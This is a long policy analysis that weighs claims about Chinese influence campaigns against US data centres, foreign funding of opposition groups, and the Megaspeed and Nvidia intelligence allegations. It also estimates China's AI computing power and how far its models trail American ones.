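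Publicizing a covert campaign is harder to justify than removing it. According to TNW, X's announcement had 3.2 million views. That is probably thousands of times as many as the posts it exposed. Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* reproduced one of the campaign's comic strips. Nimmo notes that even hostile coverage can help an operation by bringing its message to new people. Read literally, his scale would move the campaign from the bottom categories to Category Four because of the news reports.

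Publicizing a campaign can also give people an excuse to dismiss real opponents as foreign agents. DiResta compares this with how some on the American left blamed "Russian bots" after the 2016 election. The best protection is to publish a campaign's reach along with its size, and to let outsiders check both. Twitter used to allow such checks by sharing its data with researchers, but by early 2024 X had largely withdrawn from the industry's arrangements for sharing information on covert influence networks.

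### The interests of the accusers, and Beijing's reply

OpenAI and X both have a stake in the argument about data centres. OpenAI needs them to train and run its models, and its report describes AI infrastructure as a foundation of American leadership. Elon Musk owns X, and his AI businesses also depend on data centres. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told Business Insider that every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centres came from a large technology company with a "vested interest".

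OpenAI has an interest in portraying the opposition as foreign, which is a good reason to look for outside confirmation of its account. Some exists, because Linvill found the posts in Clemson's own data. OpenAI also acted against that interest when it admitted that the campaign achieved almost nothing. Its identification of the contractor is the least supported part of its account, because only OpenAI has seen the prompts and work reports. X has given outsiders even less to check.

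The Chinese Embassy in Washington said it was not familiar with OpenAI's research but opposed "groundless attacks or smears against China", according to The Standard's *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent over tariffs*. Gong and Hu (2026) gave a fuller reply in China's official *Science and Technology Daily*. *Americans' Opposition to Data Centers Has Nothing to Do with China* argues that American politicians and companies are using China as a scapegoat because they can't win over the public.

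Gong and Hu are largely right about where the opposition comes from, but they are wrong that the accusers have provided no evidence. OpenAI published sample posts and described the prompts behind them. Gong and Hu also quote Graphika's statement that it had seen no organised foreign campaign but leave out the two exceptions Graphika gave. Neither they nor the embassy addressed the claim that a contractor for provincial governments ran the accounts. If OpenAI named the contractor, journalists could look for it in the procurement notices that Chinese public bodies publish.

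## How to weigh claims about foreign money and intelligence contacts

Claims about secret payments to activists or conversations between executives and intelligence officers need different evidence from claims about fake accounts. A platform can examine fake accounts' login records and matching posts, but these payments and conversations rarely leave public traces. The people involved are also real and may simply believe what they say.

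### What would prove foreign direction

As with smuggling, the best evidence of state direction is an official instruction or a traced payment. Other evidence includes a court's finding after hearing both sides or a participant's confession. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports, for example, that Eileen Wang, a former mayor of Arcadia, California, pleaded guilty to acting as an illegal agent of the Chinese government. Even a traced payment is limited evidence, because the recipient may already have held the same views.

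American law distinguishes between agreeing with a foreign government and acting for it. Under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), people who do political work in the United States at the order or request of a foreign government must register with the Justice Department. A separate statute, quoted by Legis1 (2026), a site that covers Congress, defines "foreign malign influence" as a hostile effort made by a foreign government, at its direction, on its behalf or with its "substantial support". A rich man who spends his own money on groups that praise China may fall outside both laws. But if he does it because a Chinese official asked him to, he may have to register under FARA even if Beijing never pays him.

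### The Bitcoin Policy Institute's report

The most influential claims about foreign money come from the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026), published in May. The institute is an American think tank that campaigns for American leadership in computing infrastructure, including AI. Sam Lyman, who wrote the report, was previously public policy director at Riot Platforms, a digital-assets and AI infrastructure company, and then a speechwriter for the Treasury secretary. The institute wants the data centres built, which is a good reason to check its conclusions. Many of the report's facts come from tax filings, grant lists and published articles, which outsiders can check.

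It alleges that foreign influence reaches the American debate through Chinese and Russian state media, a network of nonprofits funded by Neville Roy Singham, and foreign billionaires' donations to American groups.

The evidence on state media is strong. In October 2025 the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN blamed data centres for higher American energy prices, and *China Daily* and *Global Times* published critical articles the following spring. All three did so under their own names, so readers could judge the source. The institute says that Beijing reveals its motives by criticising American data centres while subsidising electricity for its own. This is a double standard, but it doesn't show that the articles had any effect. The institute's report also exaggerates the subsidy when it says that China is halving the electricity bills of large AI data centres, because only some provinces are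 known to offer it.

The report describes a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders held on 29 April 2026 as the "culmination" of the influence campaign. Two of the four speakers were Chinese: Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who advises China's State Council. Their official ties are relevant to judging their advice, but they spoke publicly under their own names. Sanders had also introduced his bill to halt new data centres a month earlier, so the panel can't have prompted it. The report also says that Xue criticised the chip controls on CGTN less than three months before the panel, but the interview it cites took place in February 2025, 14 months before.

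### The Singham network

Singham is an American who lives in Shanghai. He sold his consulting company, Thoughtworks, for $785 million in 2017, according to CBS News' *Husband of Code Pink founder being investigated* (2026). The Bitcoin Policy Institute cites a Fox News review that found he channelled about $278 million to six American nonprofits between 2017 and 2023. His wife, Jodie Evans, co-founded the anti-war group CodePink, which got about a quarter of its budget from organisations in his network.

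The evidence that the network promotes Beijing's positions is good. *The New York Times* reported in 2023 that one of its outlets was co-producing a YouTube show partly financed by Shanghai's propaganda department. Tricontinental, a think tank that Singham funds, has criticised American chip restrictions since 2021, and CodePink attacked American data centres in January 2026. CBS News also cites reports that CodePink, once very critical of China's human rights record, softened its position after receiving Singham's money. This suggests that his money influenced CodePink, but not that Beijing told him how to spend it.

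There is much less public evidence that Beijing supplied the money. The $278 million is about 35 per cent of what Thoughtworks sold for, so Singham could plausibly have paid it from his own fortune. In 2021 the People's Forum, a nonprofit he funds, defended him as "a Marxist comrade who sold his company" and said he had given away most of his wealth. Singham told *The New York Times* in 2023 that he did not take orders from any government or political party. A long-standing Marxist might well oppose American chip controls without being told to, and Tricontinental's first paper on the subject came out almost a year before the October 2022 controls.

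The Bitcoin Policy Institute also treats simultaneous publication as a sign of coordination. On 27 March 2026, Tricontinental published an article about Chinese technology, and its sister outlet published one about military AI in the war on Iran. Two outlets with the same backer probably coordinate, but that doesn't show whether a government is involved.

The strongest claim about the source of the money comes from the Delhi police, who filed a chargesheet in May 2024 against NewsClick, an Indian news site connected to Singham. The chargesheet named the Chinese government as the network's "ultimate paymaster". A chargesheet contains the police's accusations before a trial, and NewsClick denies being funded by China. The body of the institute's report correctly attributes the claim to the police, but its conclusion says the payments were "judicially identified" as coming from the Chinese government,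 which presents a police accusation as a court's finding.

Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, made the claim stronger still in a June letter, which his office published as *Cotton to DOJ* (2026). He wrote that "various investigations have found" that Beijing is the ultimate paymaster, but he didn't name the investigations. The phrase "ultimate paymaster" traces back through the institute's report to one untested police accusation about an Indian company.

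### The foreign donors

The donations in the third part of the report are well documented but have little to do with China. The institute cites research by the advocacy group Americans for Public Trust, which found that six foreign-linked charities had given more than $2 billion to American advocacy groups. The main donors it discusses are Hansjörg Wyss, a Swiss billionaire, and the Oak Foundation, founded by the British billionaire Alan Parker. Foreigners may generally give money to American charities, though not to American candidates.

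Most of the $2 billion had nothing to do with data centres. The institute also cites a count by the American Energy Institute, which found that 12 groups opposing data centres had received more than $39 million from foreign donors, mostly Swiss, British and Danish. If it all came from the same six charities, it would be about 2 per cent of the total:

$39 million ÷ $2 billion ≈ 2%

The count may have missed some groups, but the $39 million may also have paid for work on other subjects. The institute nevertheless says a "significant portion" of the $2 billion goes to groups driving the campaign, and Cotton repeats the phrase in his letter.

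The institute's "cleanest single chain" begins with a grant of $1,255,000 that the Wyss Foundation made in 2024 to the charitable arm of Americans for Financial Reform. In December 2025 that group and more than 230 others signed a letter calling for a national halt to new data centres. Sanders introduced his bill 107 days later, which the institute takes as a sign of coordinated lobbying. The signatories did coordinate on the letter, but American groups do this all the time, and neither the grant nor the letter is evidence of a Chinese role.

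The institute's evidence of a connection to Beijing is Oak's grants to environmental groups trying to reduce emissions from China's Belt and Road construction programme. Cooperating with Chinese officials on pollution abroad is very weak evidence of acting on their behalf against American data centres. The institute concedes in its report that whether the three "streams formally coordinate" is a question for law enforcement, tax and intelligence officials.

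### How the claims reached Congress

On 4 June three senior Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, led by its chairman, Brett Guthrie, asked the FBI and the president's science advisers for a briefing. They cited evidence that "strongly suggests foreign influence campaigns" against American AI, according to Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op* (2026). Their evidence included the institute's report and one by Power The Future, a group that campaigns against environmentalists. *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* (Portuondo, 2026) notes that the two reports document funding relationships and similar messages but do not establish direct coordination between foreign governments and specific American campaigns.

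The letter then gave the reports more authority. Power The Future advertised it in *House Republicans Launch Probe After PTF Exposes Foreign Anti-Data Center Campaigns*, and TechNet, a technology industry association, praised the "compelling evidence" behind it. The letter and these two statements are all based on the same reports, so they should not be counted as separate confirmation.

Cotton's letter of 10 June asked the Justice Department for a full investigation. The Washington Times (2026) reported that he had "disclosed" the Chinese effort and mentioned that he has access to the most sensitive American intelligence. He may know more than he can publish, but the letter contains only public claims, and the newspaper says he based it partly on the institute's report. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, was more careful that day. In the Select Committee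 on China's *Moolenaar* (2026), he said there were "legitimate questions about data centers", distinguished open state media from "more disguised methods", and promised to keep investigating.

The Trump administration was divided. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum had said in May that some of the opposition came from "foreign-sourced dark money". When a reporter asked President Trump whether he worried that China was funding the opposition, he said, "No, I'm not worried about it."

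A House Foreign Affairs subcommittee held a hearing on the subject, called "Trojan Horses", on 15 September. Lyman testified that Singham's network had affected 21 campaigns in 14 states and helped delay or reduce $23.6 billion of proposed investment, according to IANS's *China targets US AI buildout* (2026). He said the campaigns had contributed to ten moratoriums, one permanent ban and four rejected or abandoned projects.

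"Contributed" could mean that the network organised the opposition or that one of its groups joined a coalition that would have won anyway. To measure its contribution, researchers would have to compare these places with similar ones where the network was absent. Lyman's report gives a rough comparison. By May, at least 54 towns and counties had passed moratoriums, so even if all ten on his list were local, more than 80 per cent of the local moratoriums were not on it.

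Another witness, Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, a think tank, described subtler influence. He said Beijing "cannot simply command" an American university, company or activist, so it offers access to markets, officials, data and money, and may restrict visas or apply market pressure to people who resist. A company can therefore have a reason to please Beijing without receiving an instruction. The panel's senior Democrat, Sydney Kamlager-Dove, agreed that foreign influence deserved scrutiny, but said Congress should also examine Trump's foreign business ties and his administration's handling of AI chip exports.

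### What federal inquiries have established

Federal investigators have not published a finding that Beijing funded or directed the American campaign against data centres. In July, Representative Gooden's office (2026) was still asking the Justice Department whether AI campaigners were properly disclosing money from hostile governments.

The most serious inquiry concerns Singham. In June, *China-based Marxist funding activism now under DOJ investigation* (Crozier, 2026) reported, citing one source, that a grand jury was investigating him. CBS News confirmed this in July with several sources. It said federal investigators in Manhattan had first looked into possible FARA violations, then also into whether he had unlawfully moved money through nonprofits and lied on their tax forms. An indictment on tax charges alone would not show that he had acted for Beijing.

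The Bitcoin Policy Institute argued in May that public reporting already met the legal threshold for requiring the network to register. Prosecutors seem to have wanted more evidence, since they took the question to a grand jury. They can obtain bank records and messages that neither the institute nor *The New York Times* could demand. The House Ways and Means Committee has also been investigating foreign money in tax-exempt groups, as its *Six Key Moments* (2026) describes.

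The US government now has fewer specialists to investigate such claims. Legis1 reports that over the previous year the government had shut the FBI's task force on foreign influence and the equivalent centres at the State Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), though some of the ODNI centre's work was due to move elsewhere. The lack of a public finding is therefore weaker evidence that nothing happened than it was when those units were fully staffed.

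### Does the accusation discredit lawful opposition?

Critics say these claims let politicians and companies dismiss residents as foreign agents. Food & Water Watch, which organised the December 2025 letter, called the Republicans' claims "disingenuous attacks" tied to large technology companies. It said the opposition came from concerns about energy bills, water use and pollution.

Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor, blamed the Chinese Communist Party for local resistance to his planned 40,000-acre data centre in Utah. He agreed to shrink the project by 75 per cent after pressure from residents and the state's Republican governor. O'Leary may have believed his accusation, but the governor's objections make a foreign plot an unlikely explanation. The House Republicans' letter also met scepticism because their party is divided. TechRadar's *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-data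 center sentiment* reports that Republicans head 55 per cent of the opposition to data centres.

Lyman said at the September hearing that "two things can be true at once": there is a foreign campaign, and Americans have genuine concerns. The subcommittee's chairman, Bill Huizenga, said the aim was to expose hidden funding without restricting protected speech. Both positions are reasonable. Residents may want to know who pays for a campaign they are joining, and disclosure does not stop anyone from speaking.

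Lyman's report doesn't keep to that distinction. It calls Sanders's bill one of the influence campaign's "scalps" and lists the 54 local moratoriums as others, without showing that foreign money affected each one. A fairer disclosure rule would cover all foreign money in the debate, including money that supports data centres, since many of the industry's investors and customers are foreign too.

### Megaspeed and Chinese intelligence

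Claims about intelligence contacts are even harder to check, because the evidence is usually secret. On 8 December, the day prosecutors linked Megaspeed to diverted servers, *The New York Times* reported that several of the company's current and former executives had kept in touch with China's main civilian intelligence agency, the Ministry of State Security. Its sources were American officials with direct knowledge of intelligence reports, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia Megaspeed executives kept in touch with China’s spy agency*.

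The officials said that some of the executives may have been assets, meaning people who knowingly or unknowingly help an intelligence service. They did not name the executives or say what the two sides discussed. They had seen no evidence that the ministry set up Megaspeed as a front. American analysts were still examining whether the company existed to get advanced chips for Chinese firms. Megaspeed said it was cooperating with the US government, Nvidia declined to comment, and a Chinese embassy spokesman said he was not aware of the reports.

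"Contact" covers a wide range of relationships. Chinese law obliges citizens and organisations to support intelligence work, so an executive with business in China might answer an intelligence officer's questions because refusing would be risky. Another might volunteer information or take instructions. To tell these cases apart, an analyst would need to know who started the contact, how often the two communicated, what the officer asked for and what the executive provided.

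The reports matter for export policy because of Alice Huang, a former top Megaspeed official. American intelligence collection turned up an affair between her and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation), according to the *Times* report quoted in Political Wire's *Megaspeed Had Multiple Contacts with China’s Spy Agency* (2026). Oreskovic reports that some American officials believe she was connected to Chinese intelligence. She is not a defendant in the December case, and the charges do not accuse Nvidia or Jensen Huang of direct involvement.

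### Huang's testimony and return

Huang resigned in November, and the board reinstated him less than two weeks later, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*. Nvidia said the vote was unanimous and that the board, after hearing from senior levels of the US government, was confident his return posed "no national security risk". A committee of independent directors is still investigating reports that he was the target of a foreign intelligence effort.

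The government's assurance is hard to evaluate because the administration publicly supported Huang. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he told the Senate Banking Committee that Trump had called him twice during his absence and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board. The Justice Department's lack of evidence that Huang broke the law does not settle the matter either, because an intelligence service can target someone who has done nothing illegal.

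In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his opening testimony on 3 December, Jensen Huang said he never gave Alice Huang sensitive or confidential information and did not believe she was a spy. He also said he had never received a "defensive" briefing about her, a warning American officials may give someone targeted by a foreign intelligence service.

Senator Ruben Gallego pointed out that spies also influence people, and asked whether Jensen Huang had been seeing a woman suspected of intelligence ties while lobbying for looser export controls, according to the transcript in Decoding Fox News (2026), *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*. Huang said they had met at the end of 2023, at an Nvidia dinner in Southeast Asia for new cloud customers. In May 2025 he told investors that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition strengthened them. He testified that by then nobody had suggested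 to him that she might have intelligence ties, and that he first learned of the suspicion from a recent *New York Times* article.

Oreskovic reports that Huang's relationship with her continued after Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025 and after he learned that Singapore had detained her. Huang did not tell the board about it. This shows poor judgement and that she may have had access to him for a long period, but it does not show that she used that access for Beijing.

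Huang's testimony deserves weight because he gave it under oath, but he has a strong interest in the answer. He told senators that end users were hard to identify because "they're not my customers". The day before, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had told House investigators that the company tracks the end customers who buy its chips through server makers and that it had blocked several Super Micro deals. Both statements can be true if Nvidia knows the buyer but not the buyer's own customers. Lawmakers still said that Teter had contradicted Huang on compliance.

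### What would show influence on export policy

To show that Chinese intelligence changed American export policy through Huang, investigators would need evidence of each step:

1. The ministry asked a Megaspeed executive to discuss export rules with him.
2. The executive did so.
3. Huang or Nvidia's lobbyists then changed what they asked Washington for.
4. Their new request affected an official decision.

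Intelligence records or a confession could establish the first step, and private messages could establish the second. For the third, investigators could compare Nvidia's lobbying before and after the end of 2023. Huang was already criticising the controls in May 2023, when he told the *Financial Times* that they left Nvidia with its hands tied. That was months before he says he met Alice Huang. Nvidia also stood to earn billions of dollars from sales to China. Even Gallego told Huang he thought the motive was the share price. A new argument or an unusual request that didn't help Nvidia's business would be better evidence of outside influence than continued lobbying for sales.

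The fourth step requires government records, most obviously those on the July 2025 reversal on the H20 and the January 2026 policy on the H200. Officials' notes and emails could show whether Nvidia's arguments influenced these decisions and whether anyone had warned the decision-makers about Huang's relationship.

It is also unclear whether Beijing wanted the looser controls Huang was asking for. Chinese officials discouraged purchases of the H20 soon after Washington allowed its sale again, and later kept most of the H200s out. An intelligence service could still have wanted looser controls for a few favoured users, or to keep Beijing's options open. It could also have cultivated Alice Huang to learn Nvidia's plans or protect Megaspeed's supply. A cloud company is better suited to those aims than to a campaign to change American law, and the public evidence so far concerns Megaspeed's access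 to chips.

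## How much the three instruments change the balance of AI capability

The known influence campaigns reached almost nobody, so any effect China's three instruments have had on the balance of AI capability has come through chips. But chips are only one input to AI, and by late 2026 China was much further behind in chips than in models.

### China's computing power on one scale

In spring 2026 ChinaTalk published two estimates of the computing power available to Chinese developers. The first adds up the supply:

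| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Rented chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

The companion article gives this total as 2.7 million, but the four sources add up to 2.84 million. The range for the total runs from the sum of the four lower bounds to the sum of the four upper bounds. All four estimates would have to be far off in the same direction to reach either end. If their errors are unrelated, the range is roughly 2.2 to 4 million.

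The Chinese-designed chips still depend partly on foreign suppliers, since many of Huawei's contain Taiwanese dies and Korean memory. Chinese companies seem able to use the rented chips for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data to and from China, but the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, and Alibaba and ByteDance have already trained models in Southeast Asia.

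The second estimate starts from demand. ChinaTalk adds up chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses, and concludes that they keep about 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. It assumes that inference chips in service are busy 55 per cent of the time, and adds 128,000 H100-equivalents for training. Finally it divides by 20 per cent, its guess at the share of all China's chips that are working at any moment:

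(237,000 ÷ 0.55 + 128,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The last step seems to count idle time twice, because the figure in brackets already includes idle chips. The number working at any moment would be 237,000 for inference plus an average of about 34,000 for training (298 million chip-hours a year ÷ 8,760 hours). Dividing that total by 20 per cent gives about 1.4 million, and ChinaTalk's full range of 10 to 30 per cent gives 0.9 to 2.7 million. The close match between the two estimates is therefore only weak evidence for either, and ChinaTalk acknowledges that both may be wrong in ways that cancel out.

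A reader of the supply article pointed to a speech on a Chinese government website that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a quadrillion operations a second). That equals about 1.6 million H100s if officials counted 16-bit operations, or 0.8 million if they counted 8-bit ones. ChinaTalk's three sources inside China add up to 1.8 million, so the 16-bit reading would support its count.

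### Which chips each total includes

Published figures for China's share of the world's AI computing power range from 5 to 14 per cent, mostly because they cover different chips. Epoch AI estimated in April that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, counts rented chips as the cloud company's. A later dataset, described in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs and production records to estimate where chips ended up, whoever owns them.

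| Estimate | China's share | Smuggled chips | Rented chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chips Chinese companies own | Just over 5% | No | No |
| The same, plus Epoch AI's smuggling estimate | About 8% | Yes | No |
| Epoch AI, chips that have gone to China since 2022 | About 10% | Perhaps some | No |
| ChinaTalk, chips Chinese developers can use | About 14% | Yes | Yes |

Comparing the 5 per cent for the end of 2025 with the 14 per cent for early 2026 would wrongly suggest that China had nearly tripled its share in a few months. The customs-based figure may include some smuggled chips, because importers often declared them on arrival in China.

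The United States accounts for 72 per cent of the computing power in the customs data since 2022, and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to 商傳媒, a Taiwanese news outlet. China has about 18 per cent of the chips by number but only 10 per cent of the computing power, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

China's chips are also spread over smaller sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia cost $6.4 billion and has about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

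### A forecast for 2026 and what happened

Early in 2026 Erich Grunewald, who produced some of the smuggling estimates, forecast how much computing power China would acquire that year, not counting rented chips. His median was about 800,000 H100-equivalents (320,000 B300-equivalents), with a 90 per cent range of roughly 375,000 to 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

| Source, in H100-equivalents | Forecast | Outcome by early December |
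|---|---|---|
| Legally imported H200s | 480,000 (60%) | Probably under 130,000, plus a disputed stock in Hong Kong |
| Huawei chips | 200,000 (25%) | 720,000–880,000 |
| Smuggled chips, and Ascends made abroad through proxies | 120,000 (15%) | No estimate yet |

Based on Nvidia's accounts, its sales of H200s to China over two quarters totalled less than $3.3 billion, which would buy about 130,000 chips at an assumed $25,000 each. In the quarter Nvidia reported in August, these sales were less than 1 per cent of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue, according to 快科技's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026). Reuters reported sales of $2.4 billion for the next quarter, after which shipments stopped.

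Grunewald's total may turn out to be about right, but his breakdown was wrong. His forecast depended on Chinese buyers getting large numbers of H200s once Washington allowed the sales. Washington approved more than enough, but Beijing let in very few. His H200 figure was several times too high if only chips that developers can use are counted, though it was too low if the reported 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong count as acquired.

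He also expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory to hold Huawei back. The shortage was real, but Huawei designed the 950PR to work with slower memory. Epoch AI's estimate of 750,000 950PRs equals about 375,000 H100-equivalents, nearly twice the forecast for all Huawei chips. Huawei's old stock of Korean memory and some smuggled memory account for most of the rest. Epoch AI's figures are estimates, so an audited count of Huawei's output could change this conclusion.

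### How far Chinese models trail

By late 2026 the best Chinese models were months behind the best American ones. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) had found a wider gap.

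Raschka used scores that combine many benchmarks, while Epoch AI looked only at the ability to find and exploit software flaws. Developers can tune a model for well-known benchmarks, and distilled answers help most with the kinds of question those benchmarks contain. Finding and exploiting a software flaw can take hundreds of steps, so it may be a harder test of a model's ability. Both studies compare publicly available models. American companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the gap between the countries' best models is probably larger than either study's figure.

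Some simple arithmetic shows why a large gap in chips can produce a short delay. Suppose that the leading developers use four times as much computing power for training each year, and that better methods cut the amount needed for a given result to a third. Matching last year's best model then takes only a twelfth of the computing power that goes into this year's. A country with *R* times less computing power than the leader would be behind by

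12 × ln(*R*) ÷ ln(12) months

By ChinaTalk's figures, the rest of the world has about six times as much computing power as China can use, which implies a delay of nearly nine months. The observed delay is shorter, at three to seven months, probably for several reasons.

National totals include many chips that are not used for leading models. Google and Meta, for example, use many of theirs to choose advertisements and recommend videos. American developers also need far more chips to serve their customers than Chinese developers do. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Chinese prices are lower, so the difference in use is smaller, but a company with fewer paying customers can still devote a larger share of its chips to research. Chinese developers also learn some of what works from published research and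 distillation, so they need fewer experiments of their own.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much each source of chips matters. China would fall almost one more month behind without the smuggled chips in ChinaTalk's count, a little under two without Chinese-designed chips, and a little over two without rented ones. With Epoch AI's higher smuggling estimate, the loss of smuggled chips would set China back just over a month. These figures probably understate the importance of smuggled and rented chips, which include most of the Nvidia Blackwells that Chinese developers use for training. They also don't account for any chips that would replace the lost ones.

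Benchmarks don't measure how many people or companies a country can serve, and the shortage of chips affects that number more than it affects benchmark scores. A developer whose model is only three months behind the leader's can still lack the chips to offer it to everyone who wants it.

The gap in chips is growing. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the world's stock at the end of 2025. Chinese chipmakers will probably supply around 1 million. If computing power matters as much as the formula assumes, Chinese models should start to fall further behind in 2027 unless Chinese companies rent or smuggle many more chips.

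### How the instruments affect one another

Smuggled and rented Nvidia chips compete with Huawei's. Blablová and Rahman expect Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips whenever they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Huawei lost few sales this way in 2026, since it couldn't fill the orders it had. The more lasting harm is to Huawei's software, because engineers who train a model on rented B200s in Malaysia find and fix faults in Nvidia's software instead.

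But smuggling also helps Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled memory will go into about 230,000 of the Ascend chips Huawei makes in 2026, which together have the computing power of about 160,000 H100s. That is almost a fifth of Huawei's output for the year, though the amount of smuggled memory is very uncertain. Official statistics would count these Ascends as Chinese chips.

Tighter controls make smuggling more profitable. Epoch AI's case list includes one batch of servers bought for $180 million and resold for about $230 million, and another bought for $50 million and resold for more than $103 million. In 2025 the American restriction on the H20 pushed buyers towards the black market, and demand there seems to have eased when Washington lifted the restriction in July. Beijing's own import limits have a similar effect, because a Chinese company that can't get permission to import an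 H200 has the same reason to pay a smuggler as one whose supplier can't get an American licence.

The November 2026 rule on remote access will show how easily one source of computing power can replace another. ChinaTalk's estimate of rented capacity is about equal to a full year of Chinese chip production, so domestic chips could not replace all of it quickly. Companies that lose access will have to smuggle more, split their contracts into smaller ones, or do without. Smuggling will probably rise unless enforcement improves. If it does rise, a fall in rented chips would overstate what the rule had achieved.

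### Do the controls slow China or speed its independence?

Critics of the controls argue that they give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in April that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He has an interest in those sales, but some of the evidence supports him. Epoch AI found that Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the main source of new computing power in China, and attributed this to interrupted H20 sales. Chinese equipment makers also won a larger share of local factories' orders once foreign machines became harder to buy.

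Developers are getting more use out of Chinese chips too. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that the chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. That would be a far larger run than any Huawei has published, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats the claim as unverified. Hugging Face also reports that models needing less computing power are spreading. Scarcity may well have pushed Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently, but American developers can use any methods those engineers publish.

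A Huawei executive claimed in August 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. A year later, Eric Xu admitted that Huawei couldn't meet demand even within China. His statement is more believable because it was embarrassing for the company.

Chinese developers have described the shortage in similar terms. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could put far more into research. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) describes other Chinese technology leaders lowering expectations that month. Developers may complain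 partly to win government support or excuse a weaker model, but they have also ordered millions of second-rate Nvidia cards and paid high prices for H200s. Companies with enough good chips would have little reason to do that.

Supporters of the controls sometimes overstate their case as well. CFR wrote that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output. On Epoch AI's figures, a thirteenfold increase would have been enough to reach half of Nvidia's output in 2026. CFR's claim that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make in a year until 2028 or 2029 is better supported. All Chinese chipmakers together will supply only about a third as much computing power in 2026 as those H200s would provide.

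Much of the dispute comes from treating the controls as a single policy. Restrictions on finished chips send customers to Huawei, which probably speeds up China's efforts to replace Nvidia. But restrictions on memory and chipmaking machines limit how many chips Huawei can make, and this has so far kept those efforts from filling the gap left by the restricted chips.

The Institute for Progress made a similar argument in 2025 against selling China the B30A, a weakened Blackwell chip. It said the sales would do little to slow Chinese chipmakers, because they couldn't meet demand anyway and Beijing would reserve customers for them. Beijing's treatment of the H200 has since supported that prediction. Beijing also began pursuing self-sufficiency before the controls, setting up its national chip fund in 2014. Selling China more chips would therefore probably not make Beijing abandon the effort,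 although it might weaken private companies' commitment.

For the next few years, memory supports the view that controls slow China. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73 times Huawei's Chinese-made supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from almost 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two gives the overall gap:

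2026: 73 × 3 ≈ 220

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Without foreign memory, Huawei would make only about 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, even after a large expansion of Chinese memory production. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as China makes would raise that to about 11 per cent.

The case that controls backfire is stronger for the 2030s, when China may have its own EUV machines and Huawei may be selling chips with stacked circuits. If the most important AI systems will arrive before 2030, there is good reason to value a delay now, even if it leaves China with a stronger chip industry later. The longer the contest lasts, the more it matters how much sooner the controls will make China self-sufficient. Nobody has a good estimate of that, because it depends on how fast Chinese suppliers would have improved if their customers had been free to buy abroad.
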